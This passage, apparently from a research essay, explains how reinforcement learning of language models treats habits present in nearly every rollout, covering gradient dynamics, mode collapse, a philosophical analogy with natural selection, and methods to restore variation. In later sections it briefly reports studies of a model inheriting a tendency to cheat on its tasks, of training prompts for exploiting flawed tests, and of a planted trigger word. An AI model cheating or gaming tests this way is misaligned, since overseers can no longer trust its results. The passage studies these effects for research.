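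A habit that comes late in a rollout, like the announcement, follows different text in each of the 16 rollouts. Its 16 gradients therefore differ and cancel only approximately. But each gradient is still small as long as the announcement is nearly certain after each text.

### One exception in a thousand

Suppose the habit appears in 99.9% of rollouts, and an update uses 1,024 rollouts in 64 groups of 16. On average, about one rollout per update lacks the habit, and the chance that every rollout has it is 0.999^1,024, or 36%. Only 1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6% of groups, or about one per update, contain rollouts both with and without the habit.

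That group also has to contain both successes and failures. Otherwise all its advantages are zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations handle this case explicitly because dividing by a standard deviation of zero is undefined. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that no baseline computed from the group can help if all its rewards are equal. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 are entirely correct, and the share of groups in which both the habit and the reward vary falls from 1.6% to about 0.9%.

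Training tends to make this worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, explains that rewards of 0 or 1 drive groups towards being all right on easy prompts and all wrong on hard ones. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that groups with equal rewards persisted throughout the training of agents that operate phone screens, and tended to become more common. DAPO drops such groups and fills the batch with new prompts. Rewards then vary more within the batch, but a habit that is universal across prompts will be just as common in the replacements.

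When a habit that lowers the success rate appears in 99.9% of rollouts, evidence against it is scarce but can still be collected. With the success rates above, a signal three times the noise takes about 56,000 rollouts, or 55 updates of 1,024 rollouts each, compared with 225 rollouts when the habit appears in half of them. These figures don't measure how much the policy changes in response to the evidence.

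### Neutral, helpful and costly habits

When a habit appears in every rollout, the update affects it the same way whether it is helpful, harmful or neutral. Now suppose some other change to the model lowers the habit from 100% to 95% of rollouts. If the habit is helpful, rollouts without it do worse, so training moves it back towards 100%. If it is harmful, rollouts without it do better, so it becomes less common. If it is neutral, training doesn't push it either way on average, and it stays near 95%.

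The algorithm determines how fast a habit that lowers reward declines. A language model turns token scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, which for two options is the logistic form used above. The ordinary policy gradient then changes the habit's log-odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀), so the habit declines slowly when it appears in nearly every rollout. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. For a habit with its own parameter, this means dividing by p(1 − p), so the log-odds change at the constant rate R₁ − R₀.

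The table shows how many updates it takes before a habit that lowers reward appears in only half of the rollouts, if its log-odds change by exactly these amounts at every update.

| Starting share of rollouts | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 11 |
| 99% | 541 | 23 |
| 99.9% | about 5,100 | 35 |
| 99.99% | about 50,000 | 46 |

Each further nine multiplies the time by about ten under the ordinary gradient and adds about 12 updates under the natural one.

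Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, traced the slowness to this extra factor of an option's own probability. They compared the ordinary gradient with the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which an option's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. In their example, matching pennies, the learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the best fixed choice is always tails.

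The learner using the ordinary gradient came to prefer heads and was slow to switch to tails. Its shortfall against always playing tails grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When Hennes and colleagues added a third option that always lost, the shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Under the multiplicative weights update, which also describes how gene frequencies change under weak selection, the shortfall stayed constant. The learner saw the payoff of every option in every round, so missing samples cannot explain the slow response.

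With sampled rollouts, the natural gradient gives noisier updates than the ordinary gradient. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the noise comes from a correction that gives extra weight to rare samples, which the ordinary update cancels and a replicator-style update keeps. In the example, a rollout without the habit gets about 1,000 times the weight of a rollout with it. One rollout without the habit in a batch of 1,024 then lowers the habit's log-odds by about 0.49 if it succeeded, or raises them by the same amount if it failed, while the average change per update is only −0.2.

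The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.4 per update with either method. The natural gradient changes the policy faster using the same evidence. Morrill and colleagues propose a capped version that falls between the two.

Neither method works if every sampled rollout has the habit. Suppose only one rollout in a million lacks it, and training runs for 1,000 updates of 1,024 rollouts. The whole run then has a 36% chance of containing no exception. The expected gradient is still slightly negative, because it averages over everything the policy might write. But a run with no exceptions provides no evidence that the habit lowers reward.

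### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which one style of answering could completely displace another. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two styles, with roughly equal probability. One style begins "I am Alice", answers questions labelled A correctly, and refuses those labelled B. The other begins "I am Bob" and does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels.

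They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with label A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, since its accuracy under label A was close to that of the original Gemma model. The results are averages over five runs.

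The name Alice spread by hitchhiking, and refusal under label B spread with it, although that refusal never appeared in a training rollout. If training then moved to label B, a model that always answered as Alice would refuse every question. Every rollout would score zero, so GRPO would get no signal until the model happened to answer as Bob.

### When two ways of answering are equally good

In the toy model with two equally good strategies and a worse one, the good strategy that started out more likely kept increasing its lead in probability over the other good one. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for a policy that chooses among any number of fixed ways of answering, using a softmax over one score for each.

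Suppose the policy answers correctly with a decorative heading 60% of the time, answers equally well without it 20% of the time, and uses a worse method the other 20%. By the time ordinary policy gradient training has reduced the worse method to 1%, the version with the heading accounts for 90% of rollouts and the plain one for only 9%. The natural gradient would have kept their original three-to-one ratio, ending at about 74% and 25%. The heading didn't improve the answers, but the version with it became more dominant because it started with more probability and so received larger updates.

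This does not contradict the zero average push on a neutral choice. If the model chooses the heading in a separate draw after choosing its method, the share of good answers with the heading stays at 75%. In the proof, a single draw decides both the method and the heading, and the reward depends on that draw.

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if one option is always strictly best, small changes in the reward leave the optimal policy nearly unchanged. If two options tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only optimal choice, so the optimal policy jumps. Xu suggests that this explains why a model's style can change abruptly after a minor change to its reward, and that developers can use small bonuses or penalties to break ties.

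When a habit is nearly universal, the trained policy may lag far behind the optimal one. Suppose a developer adds a 0.01 penalty for the heading, which otherwise has no effect on reward. The optimal policy immediately drops the heading, but under the ordinary gradient, a habit with its own parameter needs about 1,300 updates to fall from 50% to 10%, and about 100,000 to fall from 99.9% to 50%. A small penalty like this works much better if it is added before rollouts without the habit have nearly disappeared.

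Xu also describes the penalty for moving away from a reference model as a tie-breaker, because it favours the optimal policy closest to that model. If the reference model already used the heading in almost every answer, the penalty would help to preserve that habit.

### Correct answers that a group never contains

The alternative to a common habit may be a perfectly good answer that the group did not sample. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let μ be the chance that a rollout is correct and τ the chance that it belongs to some rare set of correct rollouts, such as those without the habit. The probability that a group of N rollouts produces an update but contains none of the rare set is

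(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that no rollout comes from the rare set. The other two terms remove groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, since these produce no update.

The table uses μ = 50%. In the last column, τ is 0.07%. This is the share of all rollouts that are correct and lack the habit in the example above, where one rollout in 1,000 lacks the habit and 70% of those succeed.

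| Rollouts in the group | Chance of an update that misses the rare set, τ = 5% | Same chance, τ = 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 87% |
| 8 | 66% | 99% |
| 16 | 44% | 99% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |
| 1,024 | almost 0% | 49% |

As group size grows, the chance that a group produces an update but includes none of the rare answers without the habit rises and then falls. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answers. When a habit appears in 99.9% of rollouts, every practical group size falls between these extremes, where groups regularly produce updates and regularly miss the rare answers.

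Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO. They measured accuracy in a single attempt and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second measure shows whether the model can still find rare solutions.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
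| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Training with groups of eight more than tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. Plyusov and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that the original model rarely wrote. Training made these solutions less likely at every group size, and the drop was largest with groups of eight.

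Missed alternatives are probably only part of the explanation. In another experiment, each maze had only one route that counted as correct, so the groups had no alternative to miss. Training could still reduce success over many attempts, so the model must have become less likely to find the correct route in some mazes while improving on others. None of these experiments tracked an incidental habit, so they support the argument about habits only indirectly.

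The paper's modification, F-GRPO, reduces the influence of groups that mostly succeed by multiplying each group's advantages by a power of its failure rate. With the exponent the paper uses most often, a group with seven correct rollouts out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one correct rollout gets 0.94. With groups of eight, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3% and single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. F-GRPO cannot add a missing kind of rollout to a group, so a habit that appears in 99.9% of rollouts would still almost never be compared with rollouts that lack it.

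### A trial in which everyone takes the drug

Medical researchers face the same problem if every patient in a trial takes the drug. They can measure how many recover, but they have no untreated patients for comparison, and enrolling more patients on the drug does not help.

Causal inference rules out this problem by requiring positivity, which means that each kind of patient must have a probability of treatment above zero and below one. Here the habit is the treatment and the rollouts are the patients. A softmax policy formally meets the condition because it never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. But if the habit appears 99.9% of the time, a batch of 1,024 rollouts will have only about one without it, which makes for a badly designed trial. If the exception occurs once in a million rollouts, positivity still formally holds, but a whole training run may contain no rollout without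 the habit.

The words "within each kind of patient" matter as well. Suppose the one-line summary (G) from the example with easy and hard prompts now appears in every rollout on an easy prompt and in none on a hard one. Half of all rollouts still contain it, but within any one group either all of them do or none do, so GRPO gives it neither credit nor blame. A developer who monitored only the habit's overall frequency would not notice the change.

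Statisticians can sometimes make up for missing comparisons in one kind of patient by assuming that a treatment works the same way in another. Sharing parameters across prompts has a similar effect. If a habit is universal on mathematics prompts but varies on coding prompts, training on the coding rollouts can change how often it appears in mathematics. This helps only if the habit has the same effect in both. If it is useful in code but harmful in mathematics, training on code would reinforce it in mathematics too.

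### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Philosophers of biology have long argued about whether selection can favour one of two traits that always occur together. Elliott Sober answered with a distinction that also helps with habits. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) states that there is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives present in the population.

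Sober used a children's toy to illustrate the difference between "selection for" and "selection of" in a 1984 passage available on the blog Hodges' Model. The toy is a cylinder containing balls of different sizes and colours, and several levels with holes of different sizes. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls, which happen to be black, fall to the bottom. The toy selects for small balls, and this results in selection of black ones. In Sober's words, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." *From Toys to Games* applies this distinction to traits that evolve together because they are connected, though perhaps only one of them affects survival.

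In these terms, a habit is selected when its covariance with reward is positive. In the geometry example, step-numbering (H) was selected because rollouts with numbered steps succeeded more often, and setting up coordinates (C) was selected because it caused the success.

When every rollout contains a habit, there is neither selection of it nor selection for it. Selection of the habit would need rollouts without it for comparison, and selection for it would need alternatives in the population. There may have been selection for the habit earlier, while it was spreading, but its present frequency doesn't show this, because pretraining or luck could also have made it universal.

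### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that traits that always occur together pose a much deeper problem for evolutionary theory. He later developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Sober reconstructs Fodor's version roughly as follows.

1. To explain why a trait is common, the theory of natural selection has to claim that there was selection for that trait, and not just for another that accompanies it.
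2. Such a claim concerns what would have happened if the two traits had come apart.
3. Only two things could make it true: an agent that chooses one trait on purpose, or general laws about which traits are fitter.
4. Nature is not an agent. And there are no such laws, because being large helps some animals and being small helps others.
5. The theory therefore can't explain the distribution of traits.

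Sober replies that selection for a trait is a matter of causes, and that biologists often have good evidence about causes, for example that DDT caused selection for resistance in agricultural pests. Fodor had discussed a version of the toy in which a filter with round holes lets through only round marbles, all of which are red. He accepted that the filter's mechanism makes it sort for shape and not for colour. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not settle the question in the same way.

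Sober also thinks that laws of the kind Fodor denies do exist, once they specify the environment. R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio is an example. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection will favor producing equal numbers of each.

Besides such laws about the sources of selection, Sober describes laws about its consequences, which predict how traits will change given their fitnesses. These laws require only selection of a trait, not selection for it. The covariance rule is a law of this kind. It predicts how fast a habit will spread without identifying why rollouts with the habit earn more, and it correctly predicts no change for a habit that appears in every rollout.

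### What the argument means for a habit that never varied

Suppose all the marbles in Fodor's filter are glass, both those that pass and those that stay behind. Then there is no selection of glass or for glass, by Sober's definitions. The filter would still let a round wooden marble through. The batch of marbles contains no evidence of this, but anyone who understands the mechanism can work it out.

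The same seems true of a language model that always announces that it has checked its work. If the checker reads only the final answer, deleting the announcement and rescoring the rollout would show that the announcement added nothing to the score. Developers can investigate a checker more easily than biologists can investigate past environments. Fodor's conclusion, that there is no fact about which trait was selected for, therefore looks even less plausible for training than for evolution.

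A weaker claim, about evidence, is correct for the training update, which uses only the sampled rollouts and their rewards. If every rollout contains the announcement, the update is the same whether the announcement helps, hurts or does nothing. Sober notes that Fodor's complaint was not the usual one about poor evidence, but poor evidence is the problem for a habit that never varied.

Habits that vary but always occur together are easier for the update to separate than the example of red, round marbles suggests. Suppose a model checks its work in half of its rollouts, announces every check afterward, and never announces a check it didn't make. The two habits have the same covariance with reward, but the direct push goes to the earlier choice, as it did with C and H. If a single choice commits the model to both habits, as when it picks a template that includes them, their order doesn't help,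 and the update reinforces the choice of template.

### Tracing a common habit to its source

A developer who notices a habit in nearly every rollout may want to know which rollouts taught it. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether methods that compare gradients can identify those rollouts. The experiment used a planted habit, so the right answer was known.

1. Nautiyal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up word "QZXBT".
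2. The model then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with groups of four rollouts.
3. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT".
4. After training, Nautiyal tested how often the model wrote "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". In three runs with identical settings, it did so in 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 tests.

The bonus did cause the habit in a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus lowered the habit's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other rollouts instead made no difference.

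About 40% of the rollouts that the gradient methods ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to "QZXBT", did just as well in two of the three runs. GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose rewards are all equal, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so a large gradient marked the steps in which the bonus was active. Among those steps, every method did about as well as chance, largely because all the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient.

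Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for new rollouts from saved models that already used "QZXBT" in 82% to 93% of their responses. The gradient methods scored between about 0.49 and 0.73 at distinguishing responses with the word from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average probability that the model gave to its own words, which doesn't depend on gradients, did at least as well each time, scoring up to 0.80. When nearly every response contains a habit, the exceptions tend to be unusual in other ways too, so anything that detects unusual text will seem to detect the habit.

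After Nautiyal corrected for this, one gradient method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. With new samples from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than chance. When all four rollouts in a group contain "QZXBT", the bonus lottery still gives some more reward than others. These differences are unrelated to the word, and the group average cancels the push on it wherever the rollouts share the same text.

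The habit's frequency in these models was far below 99.9%, which suggests that tracing becomes unreliable well before a habit is universal. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one planted word, and the fluency problem would be different for a habit without a recognisable word. In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens had a positive cosine similarity (0.11 to 0.30) with a target gradient taken from places where the model used the word. In the gradient of a whole response, the many other tokens obscured this signal.

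## How do habits become nearly universal, and what restores variation?

A model can have a habit before reinforcement learning starts, acquire it when training narrows the policy, or learn it from an earlier model's outputs. Once nearly every rollout contains the habit, there are few rollouts without it for comparison, so developers have to supply them.

### Habits that a model starts with

*Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer data. Reinforcement learning then amplified one mode of the mixture and collapsed the others. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise notes that "aha moments", in which a model interrupts itself to reconsider, already occur in models that have only been pretrained.

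Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for writing a film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already wrote it about 3.5% of the time, learned to do so reliably after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. Copies that the researchers had first trained to avoid the quotation also failed. Partial credit for similar text can teach a model a behaviour that starts with negligible probability. When a habit is nearly universal, the alternative to it is similarly rare. If the alternative appears in one rollout in a thousand, it starts out less frequent than the quotation was in Qwen3-1.7B.

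A habit's starting frequency does not always determine how common it becomes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes and found 0.49 per 1,000 words in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and none after Meta's further training. The rate was 10.62 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.09 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper attributes the differences to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is plausible, but the paper compares only Llama before and after further training, and the companies' other training differs too. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes a study of overused words such as "delve", in which Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the raw training data were responsible and left the role of human feedback open.

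### How training narrows the policy

Reinforcement learning usually reduces the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. We can derive this change from the idealised update behind the covariance rule.

1. Write the entropy as H = −Σ π(y) log π(y), where the sum runs over all rollouts y.
2. A small change Δπ in the probabilities changes H by about −Σ Δπ(y) log π(y). A further term, −Σ Δπ(y), is zero because probabilities always sum to one.
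3. The update changes each probability by about ηπ(y)A(y), where A is the advantage and η the learning rate. Substituting this gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A).

This formula is the covariance rule applied to −log π(y), which is large for rollouts the policy rarely generates. Ganqu Cui and colleagues derived it in 2025, and Chen and colleagues restate it with the learning rate absorbed into the advantage.

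Suppose a model uses its usual method in 80% of rollouts and another method in 20%. If the usual method succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%, the covariance is 0.16 × 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.044. With η = 0.1, one update lowers the entropy of this choice from 0.500 to 0.496. If the success rates were swapped, entropy would rise by about the same amount, and if they were equal, it would not change.

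The covariance is usually positive because the answers a competent model is more likely to give are more often right. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which Cui's team wrote for an open-source training library, reports that the covariance stayed positive in their experiments, so entropy kept falling. The formula predicts no change in entropy when rewards are random, but Chen and colleagues observed changes, which they attribute to clipping and to higher-order terms that the formula leaves out.

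This mechanism reduces variation in the choices that affect success and in the habits that follow from those choices, which is why step-numbering rose from 50% to 90% in the geometry example. It doesn't reduce variation in a neutral habit that the model chooses in a separate draw, because that habit adds nothing to the covariance.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that entropy falls first at tokens where the solution could branch, because the options there differ most in reward. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Shen and colleagues tracked tokens at which the model was uncertain and training had changed its predictions. Entropy there started at about 1.6 and fell faster in wrong rollouts than in right ones, so the trained model was more certain at these tokens when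 its rollout was wrong.

### Collapse onto one answer

Training can narrow a model to a single behaviour. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up if the new program gave correct outputs, and zero otherwise. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO, the model learned to copy the program it was given. Correctness rose above 98%, the average reward settled just below 1, and entropy fell by a factor of ten to a hundred. On average, even the best of 1,024 attempts at a test problem was no faster than the original.

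Copying spread because it earned more at the time. If the faster programs ran three times as fast as the originals, rollouts outside the "correct but no faster" category would have averaged a reward of about 0.08, against 1 for a copy. Soon the policy had almost no rollouts from which to learn what a good rewrite could earn. The paper's alternative, TailRL, weights each level of reward by the inverse of how often the policy reaches it. This produced more wrong programs but raised the average reward to 2.92. TailRL helps only if the rare rollouts earn more than the common ones, so it would not bring back alternatives to a habit that doesn't affect reward.

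Collapse also occurs among equally good answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph, and trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task. A program identified which answer the model gave, so differences in wording didn't count. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training reduced the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

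OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 graph problems in all eight attempts at each, but gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On Python problems with several hundred acceptable outputs, 512 attempts found between one and four. There are no figures from before training to compare these with, so they don't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. But they show that drawing more samples from a narrow policy recovers little of the variation it has lost.

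According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), nothing in the reward prevents a habit from becoming nearly universal, because training raises the total probability of correct answers but does not constrain how the policy divides that probability among them.

### Outputs that train the next model

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how developers also run a model on problems with checkable answers and add the successful answers or reasoning to the training data for later models. Forethought argues that behaviours in these outputs can therefore persist across model generations without anyone choosing them. Similarly, a population grown from an older one's seed inherits any gene variant that every seed carried.

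Forethought argues that these outputs can pass on the values or manners of the model that wrote them, even though developers select them for success. It cites an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, discarded every rollout in which it cheated, and trained a second model on the rest without the instruction. The second model still inherited the tendency, plausibly because the remaining reasoning discussed cheating.

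For a near-universal habit, the objection fails more simply because hardly any rollouts lack the habit. Selecting successful rollouts makes a habit less common only to the extent that rollouts without it succeed more often. Even if rollouts succeed 50% of the time with the habit and 70% without it, selecting the successful ones lowers the habit's share only from 99.9% to 99.86%. A habit that doesn't affect success keeps exactly the same share. OpenAI found goblins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, which fits this account but doesn't show how much of the habit came from that data.

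Habits may also spread without appearing in the text. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. This route looks unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and disappears when training changes all the weights. The effect also depends on context. In one setting, a model trained on such numbers named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

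Forethought expects that developers can reverse a narrow, noticeable behaviour by creating data to counter it, and that broad attitudes will be harder to change. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that unnoticed habits are the most likely to persist.

### Ways to bring back the missing rollouts

Several training methods restore variation in a nearly universal habit, as mutation and migration do for a gene variant at fixation. Breeding and gene editing also have counterparts in training.

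| Method | Nearest genetic counterpart | Must developers know the habit in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling temperature or an entropy bonus | A higher mutation rate throughout the genome | No |
| Prompts that ask for the habit's absence | Mutation aimed at one gene | Yes |
| Rollouts from other models | Migration | No, but the other models must lack it |
| Pairs of rollouts edited to differ only in the habit | Editing one gene and leaving the rest alone | Yes |
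| A penalty on the habit | Selective breeding against a trait | Yes |

An entropy bonus or a penalty can reduce a habit that has no effect on reward. The other methods only make it possible to compare rollouts with and without the habit, and if both do equally well, the comparison provides no signal for changing it.

### Higher temperature and entropy bonuses

Sampling at temperature T divides every token's score by T before the model turns the scores into probabilities. A habit's log-odds shrink by the same factor. If the habit appears 99.9% of the time, its log-odds are 6.9. At T = 1.5 they fall to 4.6, or 99%, so exceptions become ten times as common. If rollouts succeed 50% of the time with the habit and 70% without it, detecting that difference with a signal three times the noise takes about 5,700 rollouts instead of 56,000.

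The main drawback of raising the temperature is that it changes every other choice as well. Suppose a solution includes 100 tokens, each of which the model gets right 99% of the time at T = 1. It gets all of them right 37% of the time at T = 1 but only 1% of the time at T = 1.5. A higher mutation rate likewise produces many harmful mutations for each useful one.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that coding models trained at too low a temperature produced less and less varied outputs until training failed, while too high a temperature caused drastic fluctuations. Starting low and then raising the temperature worked best. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

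*TGRL* (2026) mixes low and high temperatures within each group, so low- and high-temperature rollouts can be compared directly on the same prompt. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 67.0 with ordinary GRPO, 67.8 with a mild entropy bonus and 69.4 with mixed temperatures. The within-group comparison estimates how much exploration helps on each prompt, but it doesn't show whether a particular habit helps.

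An entropy bonus adds λ times the entropy to the objective, so it lowers a common habit's probability even if every rollout has the habit. If a habit has its own parameter and probability p, the bonus's downward push is λp(1 − p) times the log-odds, or about 0.007λ at 99.9%. At that probability, the reward's push against a habit that lowers success by 20 percentage points is about 0.0002. In this idealised case, the bonus would match the reward's push only if λ were about 0.03, but *TGRL* used coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001.

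A larger entropy bonus is hard to control. *Magistral* (2025), the training report for Mistral's reasoning model, describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same bonus on two datasets. Entropy fell when the data was only mathematics and exploded when it also included code. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists unstable optimisation and limits on reward among the drawbacks of such methods.

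### Keeping alternatives before they disappear

Keeping an alternative is easier than recovering it. To preserve alternatives, Cui and colleagues limit how much training updates tokens with a high covariance between probability and advantage. According to verl, entropy stayed more than ten times higher with this method than with ordinary GRPO, and one version raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

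Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward instead. Under the ordinary gradient, the more common of two equally good outcomes becomes even more common relative to the other, as the decorative heading did, because the update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability. Equally good outcomes need not collapse completely, though the paper calls complete collapse inevitable. Once the worse outcomes are gone, all advantages are zero and the ratio between the good ones stops changing.

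Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group, which cancels the factor p. The policy then settles on probabilities proportional to reward. On a grid task with several equally good destinations, the trained distribution came about nine times closer to that target than GRPO's in two dimensions, but only about 1.4 times closer in four. If rollouts succeed 50% of the time with a habit and 70% without it, the habit would settle at 42%, because the method is designed to produce variety rather than the best choice. It also has no effect on a habit when every rollout in the group has it.

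d'Aliberti and colleagues save one correct example of each answer the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, much as a seed bank preserves rare varieties. Accuracy and variety both improved at three model sizes. The method needs a program that can recognise each kind of answer, so using it against a habit would require a detector for the habit.

*Long-MDR* (2026) uses a simpler method for research agents. When entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising, training returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Training doesn't start with a strong bonus because, although it helps after a collapse, it can disrupt training before then. This method works for a habit only if an earlier checkpoint still produces enough rollouts without that habit.

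A penalty for moving away from the starting model offers weaker protection. According to *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, it lessens the loss of entropy but typically doesn't eliminate it. The penalty can also preserve a habit the starting model already had, as with the decorative heading. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a habit by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the reward with the habit minus the reward without it. If the starting model has a habit 99.9% of the time, the habit lowers reward by 0.2 and β is 0.05, even the optimal policy keeps the habit in about 95% of rollouts.

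### Prompts that ask for the habit's absence

Developers who know about a habit can tell the model to leave it out of some rollouts. If the model habitually announces that it has checked its work, they could forbid the announcement in the prompt for half of the rollouts in a group.

The rollouts with and without the instruction then need a common baseline. If each version of the prompt formed its own group, the habit would not vary within a group, and subtracting the group's average would remove the habit's effect. The update also has to treat the instructed rollouts as answers to the plain prompt, or the model will only learn how to respond to the instruction. With eight rollouts of each kind and the same success rates as before, the push on the habit's parameter is about −0.05, as large as if the habit naturally appeared in half of the rollouts. Fully correcting for how rarely the model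 writes such answers without the instruction would shrink the push to −0.0002 again, so the method has to depart from the ordinary policy gradient.

It also assumes that the instruction changes nothing else. A model told not to announce its checks might check less, and its lower success rate would then make the announcement look useful.

The closest experiment prompted the model for different methods, not for the absence of a habit. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of rollouts whose gradients overlap, so that training strengthens or weakens them together. Gradients overlapped much more between rollouts that used the same recognisable method than between rollouts that used different ones. Before training, another language model suggested several methods for each problem, and each suggestion started its own group of rollouts.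 An extra term in the objective kept the strategies improving at similar rates.

The baselines, including some with penalties for moving away from a reference model, eventually dropped suddenly in accuracy. The new method avoided these drops and scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher with Qwen models and 11.5 with Phi models. These gains combine the effects of the prompts and the extra term. Using separate groups would also not show whether a habit common to all the methods was useful.

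Inoculation prompting instead uses a training prompt that openly asks for an unwanted behaviour, such as exploiting a flawed test, so that the behaviour counts as following instructions. Højmark and colleagues write that this reduces the mismatch between intended and rewarded behaviour but can still generalise badly. The method does not provide rollouts without the behaviour.

### Rollouts from other models

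Another model may lack the habit. Llama, for example, doesn't use em dashes. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models collapse onto different answers, so combining responses from two models covered more correct answers than either model alone.

Migration can change a variant's frequency even if the variant is neutral. If 1% of each generation comes from a population without the variant, its frequency halves in 69 generations. Under GRPO, however, an imported rollout changes the policy only in proportion to its advantage, so a neutral habit's frequency doesn't change on average. Training the model to imitate the imported text is closer to migration, because it shifts the policy towards that text regardless of its reward.

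The drawback is that rollouts imported from another model bring all of that model's habits. If that model is better at the task, its rollouts earn higher rewards, and the update reinforces everything that distinguishes them, including new incidental habits. The comparison is less confounded if the two models succeed equally often.

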